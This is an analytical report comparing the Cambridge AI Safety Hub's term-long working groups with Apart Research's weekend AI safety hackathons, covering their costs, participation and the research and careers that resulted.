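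They were less keen on socials. A mixer with another student organisation led to no productive collaboration, and they are moving away from socials "without a specific purpose". One disappointing mixer is not much evidence against CAISH's weekly social, which brings together people who already share an interest and could work together. Lucy and Josh, however, ran a fortnightly discussion group for six to nine people with very different perspectives, and they recommend holding socials instead.

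An event can also be worthwhile because of two or three people. More than 50 came to the launch in British Columbia. Three of them offered to help, and two were in the core team by the end of the year. Average attendance would not show this. CAISH could learn more by asking course applicants which talks and socials they had attended, much as it already asks people on its start-of-term form how they heard about the group. It does not appear to have published any such figures.

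## Term-long working groups and weekend hackathons

The working groups run by the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) and the weekend hackathons run by Apart Research both try to get people to produce a piece of AI safety work, even if they have never done any before. Working group participants had a term and chose their own question, while hackathon participants get a weekend, a theme and usually a list of ideas.

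### The Lent working groups

The working groups met at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) office on Wednesdays from 2pm to 6pm. CAISH suggested working on a research project, a policy report or a startup idea, or starting a reading group on a topic. People could come without a team, since finding collaborators was part of the purpose. CAISH offered to help manage the projects and to introduce people to mentors or experts who could comment on them. It might also pay for computing.

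CAISH hoped each group would have something to show by the end of term, but "a blogpost or just Google Docs draft" was enough. The best projects would share up to £2,000 in prizes.

The groups probably ran in Lent 2024. The invitation gives no year, but it was online by November 2024, when CAISH had existed for only two Lent terms. It also gives directions to "Meridian", CAISH's name for its office when it advertised its policy reading group, apparently in early 2024. Lent 2023 is less likely because the company behind Meridian didn't move its registered office to Sidney Street until March of that year, when the term was nearly over.

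The policy reading group was much more structured. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub put five to eight people in each cohort, gave them a syllabus and paid a facilitator for two hours a week. The working groups seem better suited to people who had finished a course like this and had an idea to try. A beginner without an idea would have had to join someone else's project.

Someone who attended every session in full during an eight-week term would have spent 32 hours on their project, less than a normal working week. The sessions were also on a weekday afternoon, when most people with full-time jobs could not come.

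No projects from the groups have turned up, and neither has an announcement of the prizewinners. Some groups may well have finished something, since a draft in Google Docs leaves no public trace. There is also no sign that CAISH ran the groups again. Luma lists a weekly coworking session at Meridian in autumn 2025, "Pomodoros and Pastries", but EA Cambridge hosted it and nothing in the title suggests that it was for AI projects. Cambridge SU's list of CAISH's main activities includes neither working groups nor hackathons.

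### How an Alignment Jam worked

Apart Research is a mostly remote organisation that trains AI safety researchers and publishes their work. It began holding weekend hackathons, called Alignment Jams, in 2022. Participants work online or at a jam site, a room that a local group provides.

The jam of 11–13 November 2022 was about interpretability. It opened on Friday at 6pm Central European Time with an introduction and a talk by Neel Nanda, who has also been a guest at CAISH's members' meetings. Nanda explained how to study transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Participants then worked alone or in teams of up to six, online or in Paris, London, Aarhus, Tallinn or Atlanta. According to Alignment Jam (2022), they could choose from a list of research ideas and start from code templates, so as to spend less of the weekend fixing technical problems.

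Participants had about 44 hours before submissions closed on Sunday, and then four hours to rate each other's work. Everyone had to rate five assigned projects before choosing any others, so that popular projects would not get all the attention. The criteria were novelty, generality, reproducibility, contribution to interpretability, and relevance to safety, which counted double. Nanda and Esben Kran, Apart's founder, used these ratings to help choose the winners.

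Kran and Nanda's *Results from the interpretability hackathon* (2022) reports that 147 people signed up and about 70 of them submitted a total of 25 entries. Participants gave 1,085 ratings. If this counts each of the five criteria separately, the average project had almost nine reviews. The international event offered $2,200 in prizes. CAISH's £2,000 in prizes for one city was worth slightly more, and probably far fewer teams competed for it.

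The jam of 24–26 March 2023 was about AI governance and required no programming. Michael Aird of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, was to give the opening talk. In its announcement, Alignment Jam proposed cases such as how to explain AI risks to policymakers, or how OpenAI should release GPT-6 safely, then a hypothetical question. Teams had until early Monday morning to submit a PDF, and the awards followed on Wednesday. An entry could take only a few hours' work.

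The report template from Alignment Jam (2023) is very simple. It has the name of the case, an introduction that gives judges a quick overview, some sections and acknowledgements. Apart Research's *AI Governance* page shows 47 entries but only 68 ratings, about one and a half per entry. Peer review had apparently failed, so the result must have depended mostly on the judges.

### Hackathons and Cambridge

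Apart listed "Cambridge" as an in-person site for the March 2023 jam but did not name the country or the host. There is no confirmation that CAISH ran a site for that jam or any other.

BlueDot Impact's *Oxbridge Varsity Hackathon 2026* (2026) lists CAISH as a sponsor of a one-day contest in London between 25 technical students from Oxford and 25 from Cambridge. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, was one of the organisers. Participants got free travel and food, and competed for a £5,000 cash prize and "fast-tracks and invitations" into programmes run by CAISH, BlueDot and the Oxford AI safety group. Sponsoring the contest gave CAISH a way to recruit strong programmers without organising an event itself. It is unclear whether the sponsorship involved any money.

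The Cambridge Biosecurity Hub, which shared an evening with CAISH in autumn 2025, has worked directly with Apart Research. Apart's *AIxBio Hackathon* names it as a partner for a weekend hackathon in April 2026 on tools for tasks such as DNA screening and early warning of pandemics. The in-person sites included San Francisco and Berlin.

A student group can host a site for a hackathon it didn't design. In November 2025, the Durham AI Safety Initiative (DAISI) hosted a site for a hackathon by BlueDot and Apart. DAISI admitted only Durham students and told them to register both for the room and with Apart, which handled the global competition. CAISH could do the same at Meridian.

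### Apart's growth

Apart has published running totals in funding appeals and on its events page.

| Date | Participants | Hackathons | Reports | Peer-reviewed papers | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2023 | Over 900 | 13 | 168 | Not given | Apart Research |
| First half of 2025 | Over 3,500 | 42 | Not given | 22 | Apart Research |
| November 2025 | Over 5,000 | 45 | 485 | 22 | Apart Research |
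| January 2026 | Over 6,000 | 55 "events" | Not given | 22 | Apart Research |

"Participants" probably means people who signed up. The November 2022 jam had about one report for every six people who signed up, or for every three who submitted. The first 13 hackathons had about one report for every five participants, which is closer to the sign-up ratio.

By November 2025 there was only one report for every ten participants. This may be partly because the total included more than 1,000 people in a hackathon taking place that weekend, who had not yet submitted their reports. More people may also have been signing up without finishing.

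Apart's paper count did not change while it gained 2,500 participants. The count is probably out of date, because Apart announced new papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in November 2025. Papers also take months to write and review, so the count would lag behind attendance anyway.

### The cost of a local site

In 2026 Apart held a hackathon with 17 sites in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. The site in Bogotá cost about $3,430, of which Apart paid about $3,030. Almost half of the money went to food, and a rented house cost $528 for three nights. Thirty-three people came and produced 11 reports, so the site cost about $104 per participant and $310 per report.

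These figures cover only the extra cost of adding a site. Apart provided the prizes, judging and online platform separately. The organiser, a political scientist who had never attended a hackathon, spent six weeks of unpaid evenings and weekends preparing the event while working full-time.

CAISH's costs would be higher because it pays its organisers. Three weeks' pay at £50,000 a year, the lowest salary in its July 2025 advertisement, is about £2,900, more than the whole Bogotá budget. But CAISH already has an office, and most participants would sleep at home.

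Apart Research says an online hackathon with more than 300 people costs about $12,500, or roughly $40 per person. Its longer programmes cost much more per person. Helping someone turn a hackathon idea into a research proposal costs about $1,000, and helping them turn the proposal into a conference paper costs about $5,000.

Local hosts also save a lot of work. Renan Araujo, who ran a site for about 30 people through a Brazilian talent programme, commented on Apart Research's 2023 funding appeal that coming up with good questions and finding speakers and mentors would otherwise have been too much. Erin Robertson, who hosted three hackathons in London, said that they provided technical content without "loads of effort" to guide the attendees. Both were supporting the appeal, and Araujo was also contributing to it, but their explanation makes sense because one expert can give a talk to twenty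 sites as easily as to one.

Central organisation also makes it easier to deal with projects that could help people misuse AI. Apart marks or withdraws these on its own platform and talks to the teams about how to proceed. It had dealt with two major cases by mid-2023. CAISH let its working groups choose any subject, so its staff would have had to notice such a problem themselves.

### Whether a weekend's research lasts

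Araujo thought the hackathons were good at finding talented people but was less sure about the quality of the research, and wanted someone with a more technical background to assess it. Nanda assessed some of it in published comments on the winners of the November 2022 jam.

Alex Foote had built a tool to find what a single neuron in a language model responds to. It takes a passage that strongly activates the neuron and removes words until it finds the shortest text with a similar effect. It then swaps individual words for likely alternatives and measures the neuron's activation again. Nanda called the project "really awesome" but found a basic mistake. Part of the tool's work was meaningless because the model processes text from left to right, so words after the point where the neuron activates cannot affect it. A mentor could probably have pointed this out on the Saturday morning. Foote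 continued the research, and Apart cites a 2023 preprint by him and others as an example of its programme's output.

Another team tested ROME, a method for editing a single fact inside a language model. They changed the location of the Louvre to Rome, then gave the model the text "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from", and it continued with "Rome". The edit had also affected an unrelated fact. The test in the original ROME paper had not detected this problem, and the team proposed a stricter one. The finding was small enough to check in a weekend. One team member, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, had become Apart's research director by 2025.

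Even the winning projects varied in quality. One team tried to find human concepts inside a network trained to play Connect Four. Nanda liked the idea but wrote that the team did not seem to have made much progress.

The next interpretability jam, in January 2023, received 15 entries. One of these, listed by Alignment Jam (2023), identified a single neuron in the language model GPT-2 Large that was linked to the word "an". Joseph Miller and Clement Neo's account of this work has more votes than any other post reporting a team's findings on *Alignment Jam*, a list of posts that Kran (2023) began on the forum LessWrong. Judging by their titles, only about five of the 13 posts on the list report such findings, and most of the others are announcements, guides or summaries of results. The list is surely incomplete, but it suggests that most teams stop working on their projects after the weekend.

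Hackathon projects that continue need much more time. Apart Research selects promising teams for a programme of four to six weeks, then for a fellowship of four to six months, which produces most of its papers. Apart reported that by the end of 2023, 10 of its 24 fellows had finished their research and three papers had been accepted. By November 2025 it had 22 papers and 485 hackathon reports, or about one paper for every 22 reports.

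New ideas may also be getting harder to find. In its 2025 appeal, Apart Research listed "diminishing returns on novelty" from its hackathons among the ways it might fail. The successes from 2022 and 2023 came when few people had looked inside small language models, so a beginner had a reasonable chance of finding something new.

The evidence on careers is also limited. In a survey after the November 2022 jam, respondents put their chance of working on interpretability at 60% on average, up from 52.5%. Only 28 people answered, well under half of those who submitted, and they may have been the most enthusiastic. Apart counted 30 placements at other organisations by November 2025, fewer than one for every 160 participants, but it could not follow everyone's career, so there may be more.

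Some of these cases are convincing on their own. Sami Jawhar, an entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics, joined METR largely because of a project at a hackathon in March 2024. He already had the skills and needed a way to demonstrate them. For someone like him, spending a weekend at a hackathon is a much smaller risk than leaving a job for a fellowship.

### Combining the two formats

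The Bogotá site did unusually well. Six of its 11 reports were in the top fifth of the 216 that Apart scored, compared with two of New Delhi's 21. The organiser believed Bogotá was the only site with expert mentors available all weekend, which may explain the difference. But 179 people had applied and only 33 came, so the participants may have been stronger. Bogotá also had two winning entries, but these are weaker evidence of its success because Apart had reserved three of the six winning places for Latin America.

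If mentoring was the reason, Cambridge is a good site because many researchers there could drop in for an hour. CAISH also has paid staff and an office where teams can keep meeting, which Bogotá lacked. The organiser in Bogotá found that participants wanted to carry on, but a volunteer with a full-time job did not have time to support them.

Unlike a weekend, a term of Wednesday afternoons gives people time between sessions to read, run experiments and wait for a mentor's reply. People can also drift more easily, especially when nobody has set a question and a rough draft is enough. A hackathon in the second week of term would give people a team and a first result, and the Wednesday sessions could then be for the few projects worth continuing. A group that made Foote's mistake would have the rest of the term to fix it.
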